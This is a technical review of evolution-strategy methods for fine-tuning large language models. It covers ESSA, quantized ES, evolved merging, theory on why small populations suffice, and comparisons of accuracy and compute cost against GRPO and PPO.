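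They also trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers. With 1,048,576 copies per step, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation, but training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Training with a population of two, which resembles MeZO, gave much worse results on the same data. This suggests that small populations work for fine-tuning because of something pretraining already did to the model.

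### ESSA and a search over adapter strengths

CMA-ES stores a table entry for every pair of values it searches, so Korotyshova and colleagues reduced the number of values to a few thousand or fewer. Their method, ESSA, first uses gradients to train LoRA adapters on example answers. The adapters are attached to the four matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. For GSM8K, this supervised stage used 1,495 examples and left 5,978 for the later training.

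ESSA then applies a singular value decomposition to the two thin matrices of each adapter. This writes each matrix as a sum of rank-1 patterns, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. ESSA freezes the patterns and evolves only the largest singular values. The rank-16 adapters in a 28-layer model have 28 × 4 × 2 × 16 = 3,584 singular values in total. Keeping the top 40%, as in the comparison with GRPO, leaves about 1,400. The table of pairs then has around two million entries, which a computer can easily store.

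At each step, CMA-ES draws a population of candidate strengths, builds the corresponding adapters and scores the resulting models. Like ES, it moves the centre of its distribution toward the better candidates, but it also reshapes the distribution so that later candidates vary more in directions that have improved scores. However, ESSA can only strengthen, weaken or reverse patterns that supervised training has already put into the adapters, so it cannot add a missing pattern that a task needs.

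Korotyshova and colleagues compared ESSA with GRPO on GSM8K, using eight GPUs and starting both from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. ESSA passed 80% accuracy in less than 25 minutes, while GRPO took more than 50 minutes to approach that level. According to their set-up, ESSA drew a fresh sample of 100 examples at every step, although they call it more data-efficient because it used only 100. With 192 candidates, ESSA generated 19,200 answers per step, compared with at most 320 for GRPO, which used a batch size of 80 and groups of four. ESSA's advantage was in elapsed time, helped by fast inference software, rather than in the number of answers generated. They list only one configuration for GRPO, and a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

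Going from 8 to 128 GPUs cut their time to 76% accuracy from about 290 minutes to just under 80. That is only about 3.6 times faster with 16 times the hardware, though they call the scaling nearly linear. Larger searches did not always help. A population of 192 worked better than 400 or 608, and adapters of rank 64 learned more slowly than those of rank 4 to 32 and reached a lower maximum accuracy.

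### Why rounding obstructs the search

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of levels. A 4-bit integer, for example, has 16 possible values. This greatly reduces the memory the model needs, but rounding erases small updates. Suppose that neighbouring levels are 0.01 apart and an update would raise a weight by 0.002. Rounding returns the weight to its old level. If every training step attempts the same update, the weight never changes.

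Rounding at random avoids this. An update of 0.2 of the gap between levels can be rounded up to a full gap with 20% probability and down to zero otherwise, which is correct on average. However, each move of a full gap is much larger than intended, and over many steps the random errors can outweigh the signal.

*Quantized Evolution Strategies* (QES; Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu, 2026) uses random rounding for the noise that creates the copies but not for the update. It carries what the update loses to rounding into the next step, multiplied by a decay factor. With a factor of 0.9 and an intended change of 0.2 of the gap between levels at each step, the running total goes from 0.20 to 0.38 to 0.54. At the third step it passes one half, so the weight moves up one level and QES carries forward −0.46.

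Storing these leftovers at 16 bits per weight would take more memory than the 4-bit model itself. QES instead keeps the seeds and scores from the last 50 steps and uses them to recalculate the leftovers at each update. This takes almost no memory, but each update has to regenerate the noise from all 50 steps. Keeping only 20 steps reduced that work by 60%, and accuracy on one model fell from 16.00% to 14.75%.

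Xu and colleagues argue that the quantized weights stay within half a gap of the path of an unrounded search. Their derivation holds for a decay factor of 1, but the experiments used 0.9. At 0.9, a constant change of less than 0.05 gaps per step never adds up to half a gap, because the decay removes old leftovers as fast as new ones arrive. At 0.58, the threshold rises to 0.21 gaps. This fits their finding that, with a window of 10 steps, accuracy fell to 4.55% at a factor of 0.58 but stayed at 13.05% at 0.9.

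They tested QES on Countdown against QuZO, a method by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *QuZO*, that estimates slopes with 4-bit or 8-bit forward passes and rounds at random:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | QuZO | QES | QES with stored leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, 4-bit | 3.50% | 5.25% | 16.00% | 18.05% |
| 1.5 billion weights, 8-bit | 4.20% | 4.50% | 26.35% | 22.10% |
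| 3 billion weights, 4-bit | 2.80% | 14.25% | 31.85% | 33.50% |
| 3 billion weights, 8-bit | 4.50% | 15.85% | 37.40% | 33.30% |

Carrying leftovers forward clearly helped. Recalculating them usually worked about as well as storing them, but when Xu and colleagues also quantized the larger model's activations, QES reached 21.35% and the version with stored leftovers reached 31.70%. Quantization may still lower scores substantially, since Qiu and colleagues reached 37.3% and 60.5% with plain ES on unquantized Instruct models of the same two sizes. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is rough.

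Another solution is to keep the integers fixed and train only the model's scales, the continuous numbers that convert the integers back into weights. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (2025) presents QZO, which does this by perturbing the scales. With 4-bit models, QZO performed about as well as MeZO and used a third of the memory. The paper's conference version reports a more than 18-fold reduction in memory compared with full 16-bit fine-tuning. Because many weights share one scale, those weights can only grow or shrink together.

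Xu and colleagues describe gradient methods for quantized models that train higher-precision adapters on top of frozen quantized weights, or that pass approximate gradients through the rounding. They object that these methods take more memory and can be unstable. Supporters of quantized ES sometimes overstate the case against gradients, as when Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), a summary by the group behind QES, calls backpropagation infeasible in discrete parameter spaces.

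### Genetic algorithms and evolved merging

A genetic algorithm keeps or copies the best individuals instead of averaging the noise of all of them, as ES does. In the two-weight example, the two best copies have weights of (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). Averaging them cancels the useless change in w₂, whereas selecting either one keeps it. At the Countdown settings, selecting a single copy would move a typical weight by about 0.001 per generation, roughly ten times the chance movement in an ES step with 30 copies. However, a genetic algorithm can maintain several quite different solutions at once, while ES has only one centre.

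Some genetic algorithms also use crossover, in which a child takes some of its weights from each of two parents. This often fails for networks trained separately, because they can implement the same skill with their neurons in a different order. Models descended from the same base model are more likely to combine well. Qiu and colleagues cite encouraging results for mutation-only genetic algorithms on networks of up to about four million weights, far fewer than a large language model has.

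Evolved merging makes recombination practical for full-size models by searching over mixing proportions instead of individual weights. Gradient training first produces several parent models with different skills. The search then chooses how much each parent contributes, often separately for each layer. If two parents have values of 0.2 and 0.4 for some weight and the proportions for that layer are 70% and 30%, the merged weight is 0.26. With one proportion per layer, the search covers only a few dozen numbers, even if the parents have billions of weights. Akiba and colleagues (2025) used this approach to combine a Japanese-language model with models trained for mathematics.

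In merging, gradient training produces the skills and evolutionary search is used to set the mixture. ESSA similarly uses evolution to adjust the mixture of patterns that gradient training has already produced. Neither method is evidence that evolution alone could find the same skills in the full space of weights. Korotyshova and colleagues note that two other methods also depend on weights produced by earlier training: GENOME, which evolves a population of models by combining their weights, and LoRAHub, which combines LoRA adapters.

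### Three ways of combining evolution with gradients

Most work runs evolution after supervised training. ESSA does this explicitly, and Qiu and colleagues do it implicitly by starting from Instruct models. Supervised training teaches the format and the basics of the task, so at least some noisy copies succeed and the scores differ. It also complicates any study of side effects, because if a model tuned with ESSA has lost an ability, the supervised stage may be responsible. Only a comparison with the model saved between the two stages can show which stage caused the loss.

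Evolution can also come before or after reinforcement learning. An initial ES run could raise the success rate on prompts where all of GRPO's sampled answers fail, which would give GRPO a signal. If ES comes second, it could still find differences after GRPO has made the model's sampled answers nearly identical, because ES varies the weights. How each order affects the range of problems a model can solve is a separate empirical question, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) studies solution coverage.

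Hybrids combine evolutionary updates and gradient training in a single procedure. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed one called Evolution Strategy Optimization. According to Qiu and colleagues, it explores by varying the model's outputs rather than its weights, and Huang and colleagues used it only in the last epoch (pass through the data) of supervised fine-tuning. By that description, it is closer to reinforcement learning than to the ES update, despite its name.

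*Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) describes GradCodeS, a closer combination for quantized models. The algorithm uses a gradient to estimate which moves between levels should lower the loss most steeply, and it samples candidate moves with a preference for those. This keeps the search from using most of its trials on useless directions. Because rounding can make gradients misleading, the algorithm then measures the candidates' actual loss to choose the next state. GradCodeS improved 4-bit models on reasoning, instruction following and language understanding. However, calculating the gradient requires backpropagation and at least some of its additional memory use, which most of the other variants were designed to avoid.

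### Tests for forgetting and safety

Korotyshova and colleagues tested ESSA only on mathematics, and Xu and colleagues tested QES only on Countdown. Neither group checked whether the models had lost other abilities or become more likely to answer harmful requests. The main results for MeZO and its successors likewise concern accuracy, memory and speed on the tasks used for tuning.

Sarkar and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments with EGGROLL also focus on the trained skill, except that they counted the distinct final answers in sets of four samples from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. The number fell when they trained for accuracy on a single answer and rose when they trained for pass@4. This count measures the variety of answers but does not measure forgetting or safety.

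The direct evidence on forgetting comes from plain ES and from anchored weight decay, a variant that limits forgetting by pulling the weights back toward the base model. Extending those findings to the other variants is risky because they change the weights differently. Plain ES moves nearly every weight slightly at each step, while QES moves about 1% of them by at least one quantization level and leaves the rest unchanged. ESSA changes only the adapters on the attention matrices. EGGROLL is closest to plain ES because it approximates the same update, but its much larger populations should reduce the random movement in each weight if the step size stays the same.

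## Why a small population can search billions of parameters

Qiu and colleagues used ES to raise the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and that of a 14-billion-weight model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%. Under the older theory, these results should have required populations that grow with the number of weights. The theory's geometry is correct, but it assumes that movement in most of the model's dimensions lowers the score, which doesn't seem to be true of pretrained models.

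### The objection from dimension

ES can learn only from the random directions it samples. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and more nearly so as d grows. Averaging over a population much smaller than d barely changes this, so nearly all of each update is perpendicular to the gradient. If that perpendicular movement does harm, the population must grow with the model.

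The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For a random direction and the gradient, its typical size is 1 divided by the square root of the number of weights. In a model with 4 billion weights, that is about 0.000016, so the angle is typically within about a thousandth of a degree of a right angle.

A population of 30 improves the update's alignment with the gradient only slightly. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits the z-scored update into parts along the gradient and at right angles to it. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the expected movement along the gradient is α, whatever the population size. The typical movement at right angles is α × √((d − 1)/N), or about 11,500α for 4 billion weights and 30 copies. The cosine between the update and the gradient rises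 to 0.000087, and the two parts would be equal only with about 4 billion copies.

Several theorists, including Vemula and colleagues, concluded that such a search must take more computation as the model grows. The method paper *Hyper-ES* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the near-right angles, calling ES on all the weights "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models. It instead searches a much smaller space built from directions already known to improve performance on the task. Qiu and colleagues' results show that ES on all the weights can work, so the near-right angles do not show that it must fail.

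### The price of sideways movement

Sideways movement lowers the score only where the score curves downward. If the score is flat along some direction, the weights can drift along it at no cost. Dailey and colleagues put this into a formula for the expected improvement from one ES step:

α|g|² / √(|g|² + ½σ² tr(Q²) + s²/σ²) − α² tr(Q) / 2N

Here |g| is the steepness of the score at the current weights, and the matrix Q describes the score's downward curvature. tr(Q) sums the curvatures in all directions, and tr(Q²) sums their squares. s measures how much the score fluctuates over distances much smaller than the noise. The first part of the formula is the gain from moving along the gradient, and the second is the loss from moving sideways. Additional weights affect this loss only if they add curvature.

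Suppose that |g| is 1, s is 0, σ is 0.001 and α is 0.0005, and that each of 4 billion directions has a curvature of 0.01. The total curvature is 40 million. With 30 copies, the gain is about 0.0005 and the curvature penalty is about 0.17, so the step makes the model much worse. The gain would equal the penalty at about 11,000 copies. Now suppose that only 4,000 of the directions have that curvature and the rest are flat. The total curvature is then 40, and with 30 copies the penalty is one three-thousandth of the gain. The angles between the noise and the gradient are the same in both cases.

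The formula also predicts that adding copies stops helping once the penalty is small. Dailey and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that they trained on Sudoku, saving it every 100 steps. For each saved version, they drew 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes. The average improvement rose with population size and levelled off at around 30 copies, while the updates kept getting shorter.

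Whether 30 copies are enough depends on the step size, α. The gain from a step grows in proportion to α and the loss from random movement in proportion to α²/N, so doubling the step size requires twice as many copies to keep the same ratio of gain to loss. A small population therefore needs shorter steps, and more of them. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove a related result for ES without z-scores, when the score changes continuously with the weights. If the step size grows in proportion to the population, the expected and random movement over a run depend only on the total number of copies scored. Their proof treats the score as locally linear, so it doesn't guarantee that two complete runs would end equally well, but it suggests that a small population doesn't by itself reduce the total number of copies a search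 must score.

### How many directions matter

Researchers had some evidence that few directions matter before Qiu and colleagues applied ES to language models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why ordinary gradient descent can tune hundreds of millions of weights with only hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. They explained this using a task's intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest number of random directions in the space of all the weights that can be trained to work about as well as full fine-tuning. With 1,000 directions, for example, training adjusts only the 1,000 numbers that set how far the model moves along each. They found that the intrinsic dimension was very low for common pretrained models.

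Training along a random set of directions can work only if good solutions are plentiful. In the two-weight example, the solutions form the line w₁ = 1, and nearly any line through the starting point crosses it. If (1, 0) were the only solution, a random line would almost certainly miss it. A low intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that solutions extend across most of the model's dimensions. It doesn't show that a model can tolerate noise in all its weights, because these experiments moved the model only along the chosen directions. They also used gradients and language-understanding tasks, not ES and reasoning tasks.

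Malladi and colleagues' theory for MeZO applies more closely to ES. It depends on the effective rank of the curvature, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of it. For a curvature matrix Q, one definition is (tr Q)² / tr(Q²). Ten directions with equal curvature have an effective rank of 10, while one direction with a curvature of 10 and a hundred with 0.01 have an effective rank of about 1.2. Malladi and colleagues showed that, if the effective rank is low, MeZO's slowdown compared with gradient descent depends on that rank instead of the number of weights. They attributed the low rank to pretraining and suitable prompts, but their proof assumed it and they did not measure it in the large models they tuned.

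*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to ES with populations of about 30. It proposes that a few strongly curved directions account for most of the improvement, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size.

Liang and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the shape of training curves. They tuned a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 100 problems from GSM8K, and its score on those problems rose, peaked and then fell, with both ES and GRPO. To explain this, they simulated ES with 128 directions, 16 with a curvature of 1 and the rest with 0.05. The search climbed quickly along the 16 high-curvature directions, while random movement built up in the other 112 until the many small losses outweighed the gains. Larger populations reduced the decline. The simulation shows that uneven curvature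 can produce such a curve, but they acknowledge that other processes may contribute in real models, such as moving from one region of the landscape to another.

They also tested whether larger models need larger populations to find an improvement. For each of four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, they scored 240 noisy copies and estimated how much the best of N copies would improve on the original. The tasks were GSM8K, science questions and commonsense puzzles. With noise of σ = 0.0003, the improvement rose quickly with N and then flattened at around 30 to 40 copies. The larger models didn't need more copies to reach that plateau.

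The flattening is weak evidence about the landscape because returns diminish at about this point for almost any distribution, as Liang and colleagues note. For a bell curve, the best of 30 draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Some copies should also improve in any number of dimensions, since about half of all very small changes to a smooth score raise it. The absence of a shift with model size is more informative. The largest model has 14 times as many weights as the smallest, so at the same σ its copies lie nearly four times as far from the centre, yet the search still found improvements. Liang and colleagues didn't measure the curvature, so their explanation for this is still an inference.

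### Random guesses near a pretrained model

Random changes to the weights often improve a large pretrained model, and more often as models get larger. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. They call a neighbourhood full of such improvements a "thicket", in contrast to a haystack with a single needle.

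Most of the improved copies were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and a copy that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another. This specialization increased with model size. A copy that beats the original on the scored task may therefore have become worse at something else.

Gan and Isola used these findings to build RandOpt, a training method that makes no updates. It adds random noise at several scales to the weights of copies of the model, typically 5,000, then scores each copy on 200 training examples and keeps the best 50. All 50 answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The copies don't depend on one another, so they can all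 run at once. On 200 GPUs, RandOpt with 2,000 copies brought Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

Voting takes 50 times as much computation per answer, and it accounts for much of RandOpt's success. The single best copy usually beat the original model but did substantially worse than the group of 50. In the main comparison, the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered each question only once, which Gan and Isola acknowledge put them at a disadvantage. When they sampled 50 answers from each trained model and took the majority, PPO, GRPO and ES all reached about 79% on Countdown with the same Olmo model.

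The cost of voting can be reduced by training one model to imitate the group. Gan and Isola used the 50 copies to write solutions to 500 problems, selected the harder problems, and ran supervised gradient fine-tuning on the solutions. This added about 2% to the training cost. On GSM8K, it recovered most of the gain:

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Original | 50 copies voting | One model trained on their solutions |
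|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 58.8% | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| 3 billion weights | 79.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from formatting, because a strict checker rejects a correct number that is in the wrong place. Under such a checker, Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points of the 3-billion-weight model's GSM8K score to answers whose format RandOpt had fixed, and 12.3 points to problems that the original model had got wrong. Together these gains are 31.3 points, but the same model's scores in the table differ by only 7.3, so the apparent improvement depends heavily on how the original model's answers are marked. Many of the "experts" near the pretrained weights may therefore be no better at solving the problems than the original model. Format corrections also made up a large part of the gains from GRPO, a gradient method.

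### Progress when every copy is worse

Plentiful improvements can explain the early progress of an ES run, but not its later progress. Dailey and colleagues recorded how many noisy copies beat the current model during 500-step runs on Sudoku and Countdown, using a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 30 copies and a σ of 0.001. A substantial fraction did at the start, but partway through the fraction fell to zero and stayed at or near it. The model kept improving anyway. They found the same pattern with OLMo 2 7B, from a different model family.

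ES can improve the model in this situation because it uses only the differences between the copies' scores. Suppose that the current model scores 0.80 and three noisy copies score 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64. Their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the update moves the model toward the third copy, even though that copy scores much worse than the current model. With billions of dimensions, all the copies lie at almost the same distance from the centre. Curvature therefore lowers all their scores by a similar amount, and subtracting the mean removes this shared loss. The slope of the score accounts for much of the remaining difference. Because the update is far shorter than the noise in any one copy, the updated model avoids most of the loss.

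To test whether bad copies still carry useful information, Dailey and colleagues scored 300 noise vectors at several sizes each. Vectors that did relatively well at a large size tended to do relatively well at a small one, although the link weakened as the difference in size grew. They also tried updating the model with only the noise from the best of the 30 copies, shrunk to the length of a normal update. This improved the model significantly less than the weighted average of all 30 did, so ES depends on averaging as well as on finding a good direction.

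When the noise was reduced to a σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025, more copies beat the current model, but training made much less progress. Dailey and colleagues attribute this to the roughness of the score. When they moved the 7-billion-weight model along a random line and measured its Sudoku accuracy, much of the variation occurred over distances far smaller than the usual noise. Small noise picks up mostly these irregularities, while very large noise reaches beyond the region where the slope at the centre is a useful guide. Training worked best at intermediate values of σ. Qiu and colleagues had proposed, without direct evidence, that ES works by smoothing a jagged score. These results provide some direct evidence for that, though only from one model on one task.

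These results also limit how concentrated the curvature can be. In Dailey and colleagues' formulas, the average copy can score at most √(r/2) standard deviations of the copies' scores below the current model, where r is the effective rank. They observed gaps of several standard deviations on Sudoku. A gap of three requires an effective rank of at least 18, so the curvature can't lie in only one or two directions. This calculation gives no upper limit on the effective rank.

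### Population size and model size

If thickets grow denser in larger models, larger models might need smaller populations. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training three Qwen2.5-Instruct models on GSM8K with populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64. After 300 updates, the average training rewards, smoothed over earlier updates, were as follows:

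| Model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0.4421 | 0.4935 | 0.5253 | 0.5287 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.8276 | 0.8387 | 0.8449 | 0.8438 |
| 3 billion weights | 0.8901 | 0.9001 | 0.9004 | 0.9031 |

Ba and colleagues counted a population as sufficient if its reward came within 0.01 of the reward for 64 copies. The smallest model needed 32 copies by this standard, and the other two needed 16. With only 8 copies, the smallest model got worse between update 100 and update 300. Ba and colleagues conclude that larger models need smaller populations for stable training.

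The larger models also had less room to improve, which shrinks differences between their rewards. One way to allow for this is to divide each shortfall by the share of the reward that the model trained with 64 copies still missed. With 16 copies, the adjusted shortfall is 7.5% for the smallest model, 3.3% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. With 8 copies, it is 18%, 10% and 13%. The smallest model still needs the most copies, but the two larger ones are hard to rank. The experiment covers only one family of models, one task and sizes up to 3 billion weights. It is good evidence that the population need not grow with the model, but weaker evidence that the population needed steadily shrinks as models grow.

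Ba and colleagues suggest that larger models contain more small sets of weights that can each produce the improvement. Their trained models kept most of their gains on the trained task after the smallest 78% to 93% of the weight changes were undone. In a model with 7 billion weights, however, the remaining 7% is still hundreds of millions of weights, so the improvement is much less concentrated than in the few curved directions Liang and colleagues describe.

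Converting scores to z-scores can also make very small populations fail, for reasons unrelated to dimension. Cho and Han trained Qwen models of 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights with two pairs of copies per step. Each pair used a noise vector and its negative, and the score was the share of 16 answers that were right. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed toward zero for all three models, both on GSM8K and on a question-classification task. Without them, five of the six runs improved, and the smallest model held steady on GSM8K.

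One danger with so few copies is that both members of a pair may get the same number of answers right, which gives the search no information. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, this happened to about 19% of pairs on GSM8K, so both pairs would tie in only about 4% of steps, too few to explain the collapse. Z-scoring does more damage because it always makes one of two different numbers positive and the other negative, however small the differences. If adding the noise beats subtracting it by two answers in one pair and by one answer in the other, both results favour adding the noise, but the update moves against the second result. Ba and colleagues found that z-scoring helped in their ES runs, so the problem may be confined to very small populations.

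### Networks without pretraining

Small populations work mainly on models that have already learned a great deal. RandOpt did not improve GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion weights. Its gains were small at 0.5 billion weights and rose sharply at around 1.5 billion. When Gan and Isola applied it to networks with no pretraining, accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every size they tried.

A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that varied pretraining allows small weight changes to produce many useful behaviours. They trained simple networks to continue a curve from its first part, then added noise to the weights and tested them on a straight line. Noise barely changed an untrained network's output. When a network had been trained on waves, lines and other shapes, its noisy copies continued the curve in many different ways, and some fitted the line well. A network trained only on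 lines was already almost perfect, so noise could hardly improve it. Gan and Isola say they don't yet know exactly how varied training has this effect in language models.

Small populations can still train some networks from random weights. Dailey and colleagues used 16 copies per step to train a network of 60,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, and again the network improved even though nearly all its copies were worse. Language models are much harder to train from scratch. When Sarkar and colleagues did so with EGGROLL, their small model's best run used more than a million copies per step.

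*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) pretrains transformers by adding noise to the activations instead of the weights. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights but only 1,000 outputs, so there are far fewer directions to search. The noise is independent at every token, so one forward pass tests as many variations as the text has tokens. Dust then estimates the gradient with the same kind of score-weighted average as ES.

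Dahal and colleagues report that Dust comes close to backpropagation with large populations and exceeds it in several settings, while using substantially more computation. They estimate that, from a million tokens upward, it is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as a transformer implementation of EGGROLL. That range is their own extrapolation and needs independent testing. They also found that a model with 243 million weights did better than one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, so a larger network didn't make this search harder. However, Dust relies on rewards for individual tokens. Next-token prediction supplies these, but the fine-tuning tasks on which researchers have tested ES usually provide only a score for the finished answer.

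## What the search costs compared with gradient fine-tuning

Every copy in an ES population answers a whole batch of prompts, so a single step with 30 copies and 200 prompts uses 6,000 answers. In papers on ES, "efficient" can refer to at least five measures: the number of answers the model generates, the arithmetic its processors perform, the memory they need, the time a run takes (including the time machines spend exchanging data), or the number of trial runs needed to find good settings. ES often generates more answers than GRPO and needs less memory. The evidence on the other three measures is mixed.

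A cost also means little without the score it buys, and researchers disagree about which method scores higher.

### Accuracy on the trained task

Qiu and colleagues reported that ES beat gradient-based reinforcement learning on Countdown for all seven models in their main comparison, but the size of the lead depends on the version of their paper. The first version compared ES with PPO and with GRPO using groups of 8 or 30 answers. The second used five PPO and GRPO set-ups. The table gives the lead of ES over the best gradient run for each model, in percentage points:

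| Model | ES accuracy | Lead in first version | Lead in second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 14.4% | 13.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3% | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 60.5% | 28.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66.8% | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 51.6% | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.2% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

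Stronger gradient baselines removed much of ES's lead on several models. On the smallest Qwen model, the best gradient run in the first version solved 0.5% of the puzzles. Qiu and colleagues cited failures like this as evidence that reinforcement learning works only on some base models, but the results in the second version suggest that the set-up was at fault in this case. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the GRPO variants in the second version scored between 14.8% and 31.0%. The difference between the best and worst variants was larger than the remaining gap between the best variant and ES.

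Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found the opposite ranking. They used the same ES algorithm with the same population, noise scale and step size, and trained two models on 200 examples from each of four tasks. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems. The scores are the highest that each run reached on validation problems:

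| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ES | Qwen2.5-1.5B: GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B: ES | Llama-3.2-1B: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.4% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| MATH | 59.1% | 63.2% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2% | 18.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons. ES was within three or four points of GRPO, as Abdi and colleagues say, except on Countdown with the Llama model, where it was 22 points behind. In that case, ES scored about the same as it had for Qiu and colleagues, while GRPO rose from about 15% to 37.6%, so the ranking changed because GRPO did better. Abdi and colleagues ran GRPO with VERL, a widely used reinforcement learning library, sampling 30 answers per prompt and applying a small KL penalty. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain why their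 results disagree with those of Qiu and colleagues.

On the Qwen model, ES accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.0% with the same three settings. Abdi and colleagues had improved it by putting the prompts into Qwen's chat format and storing the weights as fp16 numbers instead of bf16. Both formats use 16 bits, but fp16 is more precise for numbers of ordinary size. Near 0.05, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00024 apart and neighbouring fp16 values about 0.00003. A typical ES step changes a weight by about 0.00009, so bf16 rounding can erase a change that fp16 would keep. This may be why the number format mattered, though they didn't test the explanation.

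Hoy and colleagues obtained results closer to a tie. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model, on 200 examples from each of four tasks, including chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
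| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

With 300 steps, ES scored highest on every task, but by only 1.5 to 5.2 points. Across three random seeds on Countdown, ES averaged 74.5% after 100 steps and GRPO averaged 69.2%, with GRPO's runs varying much more. With Llama-3.2-3B and a single seed, ES scored 37.4% and GRPO scored 37.8%. Small gaps are weak evidence here because even the untrained Qwen model averaged 20.8% on Countdown in the ES tests and 17.2% in the GRPO tests.

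In mathematics, Qiu and colleagues compared ES with models that other groups had already trained by reinforcement learning. They tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder problems in the MATH set and tested it on five benchmarks. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ES raised the average score from 26.5% to 48.3%, while public models scored 45.1% with GRPO, 40.8% with PPO and 49.6% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops GRPO's adjustment for answer length. ES is competitive at this scale, but the comparison can't show which algorithm is better, because the ES figure comes from the saved version with the best average and the PPO model had different training data.

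### How many answers and how much arithmetic

The abstract of the first version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* lists sample efficiency among the advantages of ES over reinforcement learning, but the abstract of the second version doesn't. The comparison depends heavily on whether "sample" means a training problem or a generated answer. Hoy and colleagues trained with both methods on the same 200 problems per task, so neither used fewer problems, but the two methods generated very different numbers of answers.

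Running a model forward takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a model with P weights and an answer of L tokens, a forward pass therefore takes about 2PL operations and a backward pass about 4PL. Hoy and colleagues estimate that GRPO takes 8PL operations per answer, compared with 2PL for ES. The GRPO total consists of 2PL for a forward pass of the model in training, 2PL for a forward pass of the reference model, and 4PL for the backward pass.

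GRPO ran for 80 steps with about 63 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. ES ran for 100 steps with 30 copies, each of which answered 200 prompts. The totals for one task are:

- GRPO: 8 × 80 × 63 × 8 = 322,560 PL
- ES: 2 × 100 × 30 × 200 = 1,200,000 PL

ES therefore used 3.7 times as much arithmetic as GRPO, or 11 times as much (3,600,000 PL) at 300 steps. Hoy and colleagues don't list the number of answers, but the same figures give 80 × 63 × 8 = 40,320 for GRPO and 100 × 30 × 200 = 600,000 for ES. ES generated 15 times as many answers, or 45 times as many at 300 steps. By this count, each ES answer took a quarter as much arithmetic as a GRPO answer (2PL instead of 8PL), which only partly offset the larger number of answers.

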